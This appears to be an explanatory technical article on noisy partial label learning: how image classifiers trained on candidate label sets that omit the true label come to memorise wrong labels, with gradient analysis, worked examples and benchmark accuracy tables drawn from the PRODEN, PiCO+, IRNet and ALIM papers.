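# Overfitting to wrong labels in image classifiers trained on noisy candidate label sets, and the training methods that reduce it

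## Candidate label sets and how the true label goes missing

Partial label learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a classifier from ambiguous labels. A classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. Normally, each training photograph has one label, its correct class. In partial label learning, each photograph instead has a candidate set, a list of labels of which exactly one should be correct. The classifier must still learn to assign a single class to new photographs.

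Researchers have studied partial label learning since the early 2000s, nearly always assuming that the true label is in the candidate list. *On the Robustness of Average Losses for Partial-Label Learning* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2021) dropped this assumption and called the resulting problem unreliable partial label learning; most later work calls it noisy partial label learning. In this problem, some lists omit the true label, nobody knows which ones, and a neural network trained as if every list contained it can memorize wrong labels.

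### Why an image gets several labels

Candidate sets exist because exact labels are expensive. *PiCO+* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky, two sled dogs that most people cannot tell apart. A paid crowd worker who sees one of them can guess the breed or tick both. Ticking both keeps the true label among the candidates at almost no extra cost, which is why crowdsourcing platforms allow it.

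The problem arises when every label on the worker's shortlist is wrong. *IRNet* (Lian, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a donkey photograph that three annotators label as horse, mule and deer. Pooling their answers produces a candidate set of three plausible labels that doesn't include donkey.

Captions can produce candidate sets without an annotator. To name the faces in a large collection of pictures, one can treat every name in a picture's caption as a candidate for every face in that picture. Lian and colleagues show a scene from a television series in which the face to be named is Monica's, but the caption mentions only Phoebe, Joey and Rachel.

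Stricter instructions to annotators would help, but Lv and colleagues point out that they would also bring back most of the work that candidate sets were meant to save, because workers would have to consider every class carefully to be sure of including the right one.

In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how often human annotators leave out the true label. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Ten workers labelled each batch of ten images and could choose as many labels as they liked. They produced 502,190 candidate sets containing 712,109 labels, or about 1.4 labels per set, so most sets contained only one label. With only a few annotators per image, a large share of the sets lacked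 the true label. Combining more annotators' answers reduced that share but made the sets larger.

### Clean and noisy examples

The donkey photograph can have four kinds of annotation. An ordinary label is "donkey". A single noisy label, which has a much larger literature, may be wrong, for example "mule". A classical candidate set might contain donkey, horse and mule. The learner has to work out which is right, a step called disambiguation, but it can safely rule out labels outside the set, such as deer. A noisy candidate set may omit the true label and contain only horse, mule and deer, so the learner can't safely rule out any label.

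A candidate set can also be wrong in many more ways than a single label can. With ten classes, a single label has nine wrong values. There are 1,022 possible candidate sets if, like Lv and colleagues, we exclude the empty set and the set of all ten classes, and for any given image 511 of them omit the true label.

Each training image *x* has an unknown true label *y* and a known candidate set *Y*. Lian and colleagues call an example clean if *y* is in *Y* and noisy if it is not. These terms describe the candidate set, not the image quality, so a sharp photograph can be a noisy example. A clean example's set can still consist mostly of wrong labels. Both definitions assume that the true label is one of the dataset's classes. Wang and colleagues, in the PiCO+ paper, also consider images that belong to none of the classes, such as a wolf in a collection of dog breeds, but that is a separate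 problem with its own remedies.

### The classifier and its target

The classifiers in question are neural networks. For *C* classes, the network turns an image into *C* scores $z_1, \dots, z_C$, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$f_j(x) = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}$$

The network predicts the class with the highest probability. Training changes the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired answer. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for an image $x$ with an ordinary label *y* equals $-\log f_y(x)$, where $f_y(x)$ is the probability the network assigns to *y*. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

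With a candidate set there is no single *y* to put into the formula. The standard way round this is a pseudo-target, a vector *s* that spreads a total weight of one over the classes and stands in for the missing label. Wang and colleagues write the loss for one image in the PiCO+ paper as

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{C} s_j \log f_j(x), \qquad \sum_{j \in Y} s_j = 1, \qquad s_j = 0 \ \text{ for } j \notin Y$$

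The last condition builds in classical partial label learning's assumption that the true label is among the candidates. Training usually starts with equal weights, $1/|Y|$ for each candidate. For the donkey photograph, horse, mule and deer each get a third, and donkey gets zero. Training can change the candidates' weights, but donkey's weight stays at zero as long as the condition holds. In *ALIM*, Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023) compare this to sitting an exam in an unfamiliar subject, where a student who believes that one of the options must be correct will pick the most likely one even when all of them are wrong.

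### Averaging over the candidates or picking one

Methods differ in what they do with the pseudo-target after the start.

Average-based methods give every candidate the same weight, $1/|Y|$, throughout training, so the loss is the mean of the losses on the individual candidates. Hüllermeier and Beringer pioneered this approach in 2006 with a scheme in which the nearest neighbours of a new example vote with all their candidate labels. The training signal never favours the true label within any one set, so the network has to learn it by comparing images. If most sets contain the true label, the sets for different huskies vary in their wrong labels but usually include "husky", and a single rule that fits all of them is likely to predict "husky".

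Identification-based methods move the weight towards whichever candidate looks most likely to be true. Jin and Ghahramani opened this route in 2002 with a procedure that alternates between estimating the probability of each candidate and refitting the model to the estimates. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Unreliable Partial Label Learning with Recursive Separation*, spell out the rule of a widely used modern version, PRODEN, which takes the network's own output and rescales it within the set:

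$$s_j = \frac{f_j(x)}{\sum_{k \in Y} f_k(x)} \ \text{ for } j \in Y, \qquad s_j = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose a picture of a malamute has the candidates malamute, husky and Samoyed, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 spread over breeds outside the set. The new pseudo-target is the candidates' probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, which gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Breeds outside the set get zero weight, whatever probability the network gave them. As this update is repeated, the weight tends to concentrate on one label.

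Identification has had most of the attention in the deep learning era. Researchers have been wary of averaging because a large network can memorise its entire training set, and one that memorises every candidate with equal weight has not learned which is true. Lv and colleagues think the field dismissed averaging too early. One of their reasons is that identification methods also begin with equal weights, so they depend on an initial period of averaging to form a first preference among the candidates. They also argue that identification assumes each image has a single correct label that could in theory be determined, whereas averaging still makes sense when an image could reasonably receive different labels.

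Neither approach, in its classical form, allows for a candidate set that lacks the true label. In the PiCO+ paper, Wang and colleagues report that PRODEN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops by 10.62% when a fifth of the candidate sets lack the true label.

### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

Most defences against noisy sets rely on networks' tendency to fit correct labels before wrong ones. Correct labels follow patterns that many images share, so a change to the weights that helps with one husky helps with the others too. A wrong label usually fits no such pattern, so the network has to learn it image by image. This is called memorisation, and it reduces accuracy on new images. Shi and colleagues illustrate this order of learning for candidate sets. They trained a simple network on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images for five epochs (passes through the training data) and then ranked the images by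 their loss. Almost 3,000 of the 4,000 images with the highest loss were noisy examples, while clean examples dominated just as clearly among the 4,000 with the lowest loss. The network had therefore fitted many of the clean sets and comparatively few of the noisy ones, although more than 1,000 of the 4,000 worst-fitted images were clean. The difference is temporary, as Lian and colleagues describe how the network fits the noisy examples later in training and grows overconfident in wrong candidates as it does so.

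### The benchmarks and the two rates

Apart from CIFAR-10, the most common dataset is CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training images but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 images. A common network is ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier with shortcut connections that let signals skip layers, which makes deep networks easier to train.

Both datasets come with ordinary labels, which researchers deliberately corrupt to study candidate sets. Unlike with real annotation, the experimenter knows which examples are noisy and can check whether a method finds them. The training algorithm is given only the corrupted sets.

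Two parameters control how the candidate sets are corrupted. The partial rate *q* is the probability that any given wrong label is included in an image's candidate set. The noise rate η is the probability that the set omits the true label. The notation varies between papers. Shi and colleagues, for example, use η for the partial rate and μ for the noise rate.

Lian and colleagues ran their pilot experiments on CIFAR-10 with *q* = 0.3 and a noise rate of η = 0.3. Before noise is added, each set contains the true label plus each of the nine wrong labels with probability 0.3, so it has 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 candidates on average. After noise is added, about 15,000 of the 50,000 training images have sets without the true label. Their noise step swaps one label for another, so the average stays at 3.7.

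The same partial rate *q* produces larger candidate sets when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, where each image has 99 wrong labels, *q* = 0.05 gives almost six candidates on average, more than *q* = 0.3 gives on CIFAR-10. Experiments on CIFAR-100 therefore use much smaller values, typically between 0.01 and 0.1.

A high partial rate makes the true label harder to identify when it is in the candidate set, and a high noise rate makes it more likely to be missing. A method can address either problem. Based on a theoretical analysis, Peng (2025) addressed both in *Noise Separation Guided Candidate Label Reconstruction for Noisy Partial Label Learning*, with a method that separates out noisy examples and shortens the candidate sets.

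### Three ways to make a noisy set

Researchers do not all remove the true label in the same way, and the same nominal *q* and η can give noticeably different data.

The swap is the simplest procedure to reason about. Lian and colleagues first build a clean set, then, with probability η, replace the true label with a label from outside the set. Xu and colleagues use the same procedure for ALIM. The proportion of noisy examples is η, and noisy sets are the same size as clean ones on average, so a set's size doesn't indicate whether it is noisy.

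In the PiCO+ experiments, Wang and colleagues drop the true label without replacing it. Each wrong label enters with probability *q*, the true label stays out with probability η, and some sets therefore come out empty. In that case the experimenters "re-generate the candidate set until it has at least one candidate label". If this means redrawing the whole set, the true label gets another chance to enter, and the real noise rate falls below η. For CIFAR-10 at *q* = 0.1 and η = 0.3, all nine wrong labels stay out with probability 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, and the proportion of noisy sets among those that are not empty is

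$$\frac{0.3 \times (1 - 0.9^9)}{1 - 0.3 \times 0.9^9} \approx 0.21$$

That would be about 10,400 noisy images instead of 15,000, a figure calculated from the paper's wording rather than counted in the data. The released training script, *train_pico_plus.py*, doesn't show how empty sets are redrawn, because it only passes the two rates to a separate data loader. If the loader redraws only the wrong labels and keeps the true label out, the rate stays at 30%. The redraw method matters most when *q* is small, because empty sets are then common. With the script's defaults of *q* = 0.1 and η = 0.2, a full redraw would lower the noise rate from a nominal 20% to about 13%.

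Shi and colleagues corrupt the label before they build the candidate set. With probability η they replace the true label with another class chosen at random. They then treat the replacement as if it were true and add each remaining label with probability *q*. This follows one of the scenarios that Lv and colleagues formalised, in which an annotator mistakes one class for another and then lists alternatives to the mistaken answer. The true label can still return to the set. If "mule" replaces "donkey", for example, donkey becomes one of the remaining labels and is added with probability *q*, which makes the example clean again. Unless the code prevents this, the real noise rate is η(1 − *q*), which is 21% for *q* = 0.3 and η = 0.3.

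The table gives the same calculation for all three procedures on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.3. The calculation assumes that PiCO+ redraws whole sets and that the original label can return after a flip.

| Procedure | Used by | Noisy sets at *q* = 0.1 | Noisy sets at *q* = 0.3 | Average set size at *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the true label, redraw empty sets | Wang and colleagues, for PiCO+ | 21% | 29% | 3.4 |
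| Swap the true label for a non-candidate | Lian and colleagues; Xu and colleagues | 30% | 30% | 3.7 |
| Flip the label, then add candidates | Shi and colleagues | 27% | 21% | 3.7 |

As *q* rises, the noise rate produced by dropping gets closer to the nominal rate, while the rate produced by flipping gets further from it. This is one reason to be careful when comparing published scores across papers.

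All three procedures unrealistically choose wrong labels uniformly, so a photograph of a cat is as likely to get the label "truck" as "dog". In the Mechanical Turk annotations of CIFAR-10 that Wang and colleagues collected, some wrong labels are far more common than others, depending on the true class. Lv and colleagues allow for such differences in their mathematical description of the flip. They also describe a more hostile case, in which a spammer submits exactly the labels that an honest annotator would have left out.

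## How training inside the candidate set produces confident errors

When a candidate set omits the true label, ordinary partial label training lowers the network's score for the true class at every step on that image. The loss has this effect whichever wrong candidate gets the most weight. Methods that update the pseudo-target from the network's own output also turn a slight preference for one wrong candidate into a confident prediction.

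### The gradient is prediction minus target

Gradient descent changes each number in a network by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The effect of a candidate set is easiest to see on the scores $z_1, \dots, z_C$ that the softmax turns into probabilities, usually called logits. The logarithm of a softmax output is $\log f_j(x) = z_j - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Because the target weights $s_j$ add up to one, the cross-entropy loss becomes

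$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{C} s_j z_j + \log \sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}$$

and its derivative, with the target held fixed, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = f_j(x) - s_j$$

A class's score therefore rises when its target is above its predicted probability and falls when its target is below it.

Every class outside the candidate set has a target of zero, so its gradient is $f_j(x)$, which is always positive, and training lowers its score. This is desirable in a clean example, where only wrong classes are outside the set. In a noisy example the true class is outside too, and its score falls fastest when the network is most confident in the right answer. Redistributing weight among the candidates can't change that. Wang and colleagues attribute the severe overfitting of existing methods on noisy sets to restricting training to the candidates.

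### How PRODEN's target follows the prediction

Lv, Xu and colleagues introduced PRODEN in *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning* (2020). They first considered counting only the candidate with the lowest loss, but if a wrong label has the lowest loss at the start, "the optimization will focus on the wrong label till the end". PRODEN instead shifts the weight gradually. It begins with equal weights, then rescales the network's output within the candidate set with each small batch of images. Candidate *j*'s target becomes $f_j(x)/P$, where *P* is the total probability that the network gives to the candidates. In tests with clean sets on four image datasets, PRODEN beat both a variant that moved all the weight to the leading candidate at every step and one that kept the weights equal throughout.

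Dividing by *P* also has a theoretical justification. *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* (2020) derives the same algorithm from probability theory, assuming that all candidate sets containing the true label are equally likely. The weight $f_j(x)/P$ is then the probability that candidate *j* is true, given the set and the network's estimates. The paper proves that the resulting classifier approaches the best available one as the training data grow. It gives labels outside the candidate set zero weight because they "can never be the correct label". This is false for a noisy example, whose true label is outside the set, so dividing by *P* shifts the true label's probability to the wrong candidates.

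Putting PRODEN's target into the gradient shows what happens inside the set. For each candidate,

$$f_j(x) - \frac{f_j(x)}{P} = -f_j(x)\,\frac{1-P}{P}$$

Each candidate's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable candidate's score rises most. That candidate then gets a larger share of the next target, which raises its score further.

Researchers call this kind of feedback confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines it as overfitting to incorrect labels that the network predicted. The paper studies semi-supervised learning, in which only some of the training images have labels and the network's predictions serve as labels for the rest. Training on a wrong prediction makes the network more confident in it and more resistant to correction. The network can still recover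 from the error on an unlabelled image, because the training target may give weight to any class, whereas a candidate set that omits the correct class excludes it from the target from the start.

### A worked example

Suppose there are four classes, and the network is given a photograph of a donkey whose candidate labels are mule and horse. Because it has learned from other images of donkeys, it gives donkey a probability of 0.60, mule 0.20, horse 0.10 and deer 0.10. The candidates' probabilities sum to 0.30, so PRODEN divides each by 0.30, which gives targets of 0.67 for mule and 0.33 for horse.

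The gradient is then 0.60 for donkey, −0.47 for mule, −0.23 for horse and 0.10 for deer. For simplicity, we treat the four scores as free numbers. At each step, we subtract the whole gradient from them and recompute the target.

| Steps taken | Donkey (true) | Mule | Horse | Deer | Mule's weight in the next target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
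| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.88 |

After one step donkey and mule are nearly equal, and after two the network predicts mule. It predicts mule rather than horse because it happened to give mule 0.20 at the start and horse only 0.10, not because the annotation favoured mule.

The original prediction contained enough information to avoid this. Suppose we knew that 30% of sets were noisy and that the noise came from the swap procedure, which replaces the true label with one from outside the set. With four classes and two candidates, Bayes' rule would multiply each candidate's probability by 0.7 and each other class's by 0.3. After rescaling, donkey would still have the highest target probability, at 0.43, even though the annotator left it out, followed by mule at 0.33, horse at 0.17 and deer at 0.07.

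Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning*, proved where this process ends in a simple case. They studied the loss $-\log P$, which has the same gradient as PRODEN's loss if the target is recomputed at every step. Their theorem covers softmax regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, trained on one example. Gradient descent eventually puts all the probability on whichever candidate started highest, a result they call winner-take-all. (Candidates that tie for the highest starting probability share it equally.)

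Convergence can be slow because the factor $(1-P)/P$ in the gradient shrinks as the candidates absorb the remaining probability, which makes the steps smaller. In one of the paper's three-class demonstrations, convergence took between 8,374 and 9,906 steps, depending on the starting point. In the worked example, however, the true class loses most of its probability within the first few steps.

Winner-take-all can cause errors even when the true label is in every set. Zombori and colleagues built a dataset of ten copies of one input, with 100 possible classes. Each copy's candidate set contained the true label and nine of the same ten wrong labels. Each set omitted a different wrong label, so only the true label appeared in all ten. They trained a small network from 1,000 random starting points. With equal weights on the candidates, average training accuracy was 79.7%. PRODEN's weighting did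 far worse, because a wrong label that started above the true one often stayed there. The feedback on clean sets can therefore strengthen either the true label or a wrong one, depending on which leads early, while on noisy sets it can only strengthen a wrong label.

### How clean images push back

The worked example leaves out the rest of the training data. In a real network, the scores can't change independently because they depend on weights shared by every image. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, write an image's contribution to the gradient on the weights as the difference between prediction and target, multiplied by a matrix describing how each weight affects each score. Two donkey photographs with similar features have similar matrices, so a gradient step on one also changes the scores of the other. Clean donkey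 photographs can therefore raise the donkey score on the noisy one, which is also why that score could start at 0.60.

A clean photograph with the candidates donkey and horse can partly cancel the noisy one. If its prediction is also 0.60 for donkey, its PRODEN target for donkey is 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86, so it pushes the donkey score up with a strength of 0.26. The noisy photograph pushes the score down with a strength of 0.60. If both affected the weights in the same way, it would take about 2.3 clean images to cancel one noisy image.

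The balance gets worse as the network improves. Suppose the network gives donkey 0.95 and horse 0.01 on both photographs. The clean image now pushes the donkey score up with a strength of only about 0.04, because the prediction nearly matches the target, while the noisy image pushes it down with a strength of 0.95. Cancelling the noisy image's push would take about 24 clean images.

Liu and colleagues proved that a similar shift happens when each example has a single label and some labels are wrong. They studied a linear classifier separating two clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. At first, all examples contribute to the gradient with similar strength. Most labels are correct, so the average step improves the classifier, and its accuracy rises even on wrongly labelled points. As the classifier fits the correctly labelled points, their contributions shrink and those from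 wrongly labelled points grow. The classifier eventually memorises every wrong label, because a space with that many dimensions has enough directions that distinguish individual points without helping to separate the classes.

The proof assumes that the examples form tight clusters and have slightly fewer dimensions than there are examples, and it doesn't cover candidate sets. But the formula for the gradient on the weights is the same for any target, so the same shift in strength should occur with noisy candidate sets. The donkey calculation shows this shift for PRODEN's target.

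Early training on a noisy set can also prevent a network from learning the right label from clean sets later. In another demonstration, Zombori and colleagues trained a network on one input with the set {B, C} for 20 steps, then for 200 steps on the same input with the sets {A, B} and {A, C}, which have only A in common. With the $-\log P$ loss, the network always recovered A when there were three possible classes, but it failed in 20% of 30 runs with ten classes and in all ten runs with 100 classes. Training on the two later sets strengthened B and C, which already had higher probabilities than A, instead of A.

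### What equal weights prevent

An average-based method gives every candidate label a fixed, equal weight, so the network's predictions can't affect the target. For the donkey photograph, the targets for mule and horse would both stay at 0.5. After ten steps from the same starting point, the predicted probabilities are 0.06 for donkey, 0.45 each for mule and horse, and 0.04 for deer.

Equal weights remove the feedback inside the candidate set. Neither wrong label comes to dominate, because training lowers a candidate's score once its probability rises above its equal share. The true class still ends at a probability of only 0.06, compared with 0.05 for PRODEN, because training continues to lower the scores of all classes outside the set.

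Equal weights also do harm on clean examples. If the candidates were donkey, mule and horse, each would have a target of one third, so a network that correctly gave donkey a probability of 0.60 would be trained to lower it. Zombori and colleagues found that equal weights resisted distracting labels very well on artificial data but were clearly worse than most other losses on CIFAR-10 with added wrong labels. Real images share enough structure that following the network's early predictions usually helps, at least while the true label is in the set.

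### Compared with a single wrong label

A single wrong label raises the probability of the wrong class faster than a candidate set does. If the donkey photograph were labeled "mule", the target for mule would be 1 from the start, and two steps would raise its predicted probability from 0.20 to 0.66, compared with 0.50 for the candidate set. The two cases differ more in where the error comes from and how hard it is to undo than in speed.

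When a candidate set contains several wrong labels, the network's own output determines which one it learns, and this tends to be the one it already rated most plausible. The error therefore depends partly on the network and can change with the random starting weights, even when the annotations stay the same. With only a single label per image, the annotator determines which wrong answer the network learns, and that answer may look nothing like the image.

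The way PRODEN updates its target makes the error harder to undo. Liu and colleagues describe label correction, a family of methods for single labels that replace suspect labels with the network's early predictions. This can work because those predictions are often right even for wrongly labelled images. PRODEN also builds its targets from predictions, but it discards predictions for labels outside the candidate set. In the worked example, it discarded the 0.60 for donkey, which was the most useful part of the prediction.

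*Diffusion Disambiguation Models for Partial Label Learning* (2025) distinguishes partial label learning, which has to select the true label from several candidates, from noisy-label learning, which has to correct a single corrupted label. A noisy candidate set has to be corrected before the true label can be selected from it, but PRODEN only performs the selection step.

### A bound on the error

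Peng approaches noisy sets from a different direction and asks how much they can cost a classifier in the worst case. The theorem compares two classifiers. One, $\hat f$, has the lowest average loss on the candidate sets in the training data. The other, $f^*$, has the lowest expected loss on true labels among all the classifiers the network could represent. Writing *R* for the expected loss on true labels, η for the noise rate and α for the average size of the clean candidate sets, the bound is

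$$R(\hat f) - R(f^*) \le 2\left(1 - \frac{1-\eta}{\alpha}\right)M + 4\sqrt{2}\,\rho \sum_{y=1}^{C} \mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{H}_y) + 2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ for *n* training images. *M* is the largest value the loss can take, and ρ limits how quickly the loss can change with the network's output. The quantity $\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{H}_y)$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available classifiers can fit random noise.

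The last two terms come from the finite sample, while the first comes from the candidate sets and doesn't shrink with more data. Peng derives the first term by bounding the gap between the average loss over the candidates and the loss on the true label. For a clean example with $|Y|$ candidates, the gap is at most $(|Y|-1)/|Y|$ times $M$, because the true label already has a weight of $1/|Y|$. For a noisy example, it can reach $M$. Averaging over the dataset gives a bound of $(1 - (1-\eta)/\alpha)M$, and the factor of two appears because Peng applies this bound once for each classifier.

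So the bound gets tighter with fewer noisy sets and with shorter sets, but at common benchmark settings it is too loose to constrain the actual error. For CIFAR-10 with *q* = 0.3 and η = 0.3, α is 3.7 and the first term is about 1.62*M*. The loss lies between 0 and *M*, so the difference between two expected losses can never exceed *M*. Even with no noisy sets, the first term would be 1.46*M*. It falls below *M* only when α is less than 2(1 − η), or fewer than 1.4 candidates per clean set at a noise rate of 30%. Some human annotations meet this condition. For Benthic, a crowdsourced image dataset that Peng prepared with a noise rate of 12% and an average of 1.12 labels per image, the first term is roughly 0.43*M*.

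The theorem's assumptions also exclude much of what happens in practice. Cross-entropy is unbounded, so the theorem covers it only if the predicted probabilities are kept away from zero. The theorem also assumes equal weights on the candidates, which excludes PRODEN's changing targets and the feedback they create. Because $\hat f$ is the exact minimiser of the training loss, the bound doesn't describe the network during training. It therefore can't show that a network first learns the correct class of a noisy image and later forgets it, or when it would be best to stop training.

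## Signs of overfitting in learning curves and feature space

Memorising wrong candidate labels affects how a network's accuracy changes during training and how the network groups images internally. Researchers can measure both on benchmarks, where they know the true labels, but someone training on real annotations would see only some of the signs.

### The IRNet pilot experiment

The most detailed measurements come from a pilot experiment by Lian and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with *q* = 0.3 and η = 0.3. They trained a network on the corrupted candidate sets and used the true labels to track clean and noisy examples separately. At each epoch, they measured how well the network's outputs separated noisy examples from clean ones and how often those outputs identified a noisy example's true label.

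For the separation they used the margin between the most probable candidate and the most probable label outside the set:

$$m(x) = \max_{j \in Y} f_j(x) - \max_{j \notin Y} f_j(x)$$

A negative margin means the network prefers a label outside the set, which suggests the set is wrong. The donkey photograph in the worked example above starts with a margin of 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40. The margin rises to +0.25 after two training steps and +0.76 after ten, so the photograph now looks like a clean example.

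Lian and colleagues summarised the separation with the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible rule that uses only the margin. They gave clean and noisy examples equal prior weight and estimated the distribution of margins in each group from histograms, so the error is

$$\frac{1}{2} \int \min\{\,p(m \mid \text{clean}),\; p(m \mid \text{noisy})\,\}\, dm$$

If the two distributions were identical, this value would be 0.50, the same as guessing. The lowest value during training was 0.14, which is much better than guessing. But a rule that misjudged 14% of each group would flag about 12,900 of the 15,000 noisy examples and 4,900 of the 35,000 clean ones, so more than a quarter of the flagged examples would be clean. The histograms require knowing which examples are noisy, so 0.14 is a limit for detection from the margin, not the performance of a usable detector.

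The other measure, hit accuracy, is the percentage of noisy examples for which the network's most probable label outside the candidate set is the true one. Candidate sets contain 3.7 labels on average, which leaves 6.3 outside, so a random pick from those would be right 1/6.3 = 15.87% of the time. The network peaked at 79.47%, so at that point it had learned the correct class of most noisy images even though their candidate sets excluded it.

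Both measures improved early in training and then got worse. Hit accuracy peaked at epoch 143 and the Bayes error was lowest at epoch 149, out of a maximum of 1,000 epochs.

The margin gets worse because training on a noisy set raises the candidates' scores and lowers all the others, as in the donkey example. The decline in hit accuracy is less obvious, because that measure compares only labels outside the set, and training lowers all of their scores. But training lowers each score in proportion to the label's probability, so the leading label's score falls fastest. In the worked example, donkey starts six times as probable as deer (0.60 against 0.10) and ends less than twice as probable (0.05 against 0.03). Donkey still counts as a hit, but a small change caused by training on other images could now put deer ahead.

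Most margins in the pilot stayed between −0.03 and 0.03 throughout training, and examples with margins below −0.008 were very likely to be noisy. These values are puzzlingly small for differences between probabilities, since a confident prediction should give a margin close to 1 or −1. The −0.008 cut-off may therefore not work in other implementations.

### Why accuracy falls and then partly recovers

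Lian and colleagues also tracked accuracy on held-out validation images. It reached its first peak at epoch 154, close to the best epochs for the other two measures, then fell and later rose slowly to a stable level.

The early rise and the fall occur because the classifier learns the clean sets first and the noisy ones later, as described above. The proportion of clean examples whose most probable candidate is the true label kept rising throughout training, and Lian and colleagues conclude that the late recovery came when this gain outweighed the harm from the noisy examples.

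That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the rising proportion describes training images, and a network can improve on those by memorising them. Two other factors may have contributed. Once the network has fitted a noisy set, its prediction matches the target and the gradient from that image almost vanishes, so the image does little further harm. Lian and colleagues also reduced the learning rate gradually towards the end of training, which often raises accuracy by itself.

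Whatever its cause, the recovery can mislead someone who looks only at the later epochs. They would see accuracy rise and level off, as in a healthy training run, and might keep a network considerably worse than the one from epoch 154.

### The gap between best and final accuracy

The best-last gap measures this loss as the best test accuracy during training minus the accuracy at the final epoch. Lian and colleagues report it for PiCO, a partial label method that also trains the network to place images with the same predicted class close together. The table gives PiCO's best and final accuracy at η = 0.3, in per cent.

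| Dataset and partial rates | Lowest *q* | Middle *q* | Highest *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (0.1, 0.3, 0.5) | 84.96 → 77.94 | 82.25 → 74.76 | 68.75 → 66.64 |
| CIFAR-100 (0.01, 0.03, 0.05) | 58.97 → 54.55 | 58.64 → 53.22 | 58.18 → 52.81 |
| MNIST (0.1, 0.3, 0.5) | 99.00 → 90.41 | 98.92 → 88.32 | 98.70 → 81.41 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (0.1, 0.3, 0.5) | 96.53 → 87.11 | 95.34 → 85.06 | 90.87 → 78.41 |

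(When they added IRNet's label correction to PiCO, every gap was below 0.4 points.)

The largest gap is on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits and the easiest of the four. At *q* = 0.5, the error rate rises from a low of 1.3% to 18.6%, probably because the network learns the digits almost perfectly early on and the noisy images soon dominate the gradient. Kuzushiji-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, shows a similar pattern.

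The gap is informative only alongside the best accuracy, because a network that overfits can still have a small gap if it never became very accurate and so had less to lose. On CIFAR-10 at *q* = 0.5, the gap is only 2.11 points, but the best accuracy is already 16 points lower than at *q* = 0.1.

A large gap doesn't prove that candidate sets omit the true label. In the PiCO+ paper, Wang and colleagues saw severe overfitting on clean CIFAR-100 candidate sets when they kept the candidates' weights equal throughout training. Lian and colleagues don't report gaps at η = 0.

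### How accuracy falls as the noise rate rises

The main comparisons by Lian and colleagues use the best accuracy from each run, so they understate how much accuracy a user would lose by training to the end. Even so, the accuracy of ordinary partial label methods falls quickly as more candidate sets omit the true label. The table below gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for four of these methods. RC uses the same algorithm as PRODEN, LWS balances the losses on labels inside and outside the set, and CR-DPLL trains the network to give consistent outputs for altered copies of an image. The CR-DPLL figures come from Xu and colleagues. Their figures for the other three methods are identical to those of Lian and colleagues, and the two papers share authors, so they count as one set of measurements.

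| Method | *q* = 0.1, η = 0.1 | *q* = 0.1, η = 0.3 | *q* = 0.5, η = 0.1 | *q* = 0.5, η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC | 80.87 | 75.24 | 72.46 | 49.74 |
| LWS | 82.97 | 74.28 | 70.41 | 39.42 |
| PiCO | 90.78 | 84.96 | 88.11 | 68.75 |
| CR-DPLL | 93.48 | 86.19 | 91.10 | 73.78 |

Raising the noise rate from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers performance by 6 to 9 points at *q* = 0.1, but by 17 to 31 points at *q* = 0.5.

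How often each label appears helps explain the difference. Under the swap procedure, the true label appears in a fraction 1 − η of the sets. Each of the nine wrong labels appears in a fraction *q* + η/9, where the η/9 comes from the swap adding one wrong label to every noisy set. At η = 0.3 and *q* = 0.1, the true label appears in 70% of sets and each wrong label in about 13%. At *q* = 0.5, each wrong label appears in about 53%, so the true label stands out much less.

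Wang and colleagues tested PiCO and PRODEN at higher noise rates, with their own procedure for dropping the true label:

| Dataset and method | η = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (*q* = 0.5), PiCO | 93.58 | 87.79 | 80.07 | 64.79 | 34.59 | – |
| CIFAR-10 (*q* = 0.5), PRODEN | 87.78 | 81.97 | 77.15 | 50.32 | 29.68 | – |
| CIFAR-100 (*q* = 0.05), PiCO | 72.74 | 66.29 | 59.81 | 52.18 | 44.17 | 35.51 |
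| CIFAR-100 (*q* = 0.05), PRODEN | 60.73 | 53.40 | 46.11 | 39.19 | 33.64 | 26.91 |

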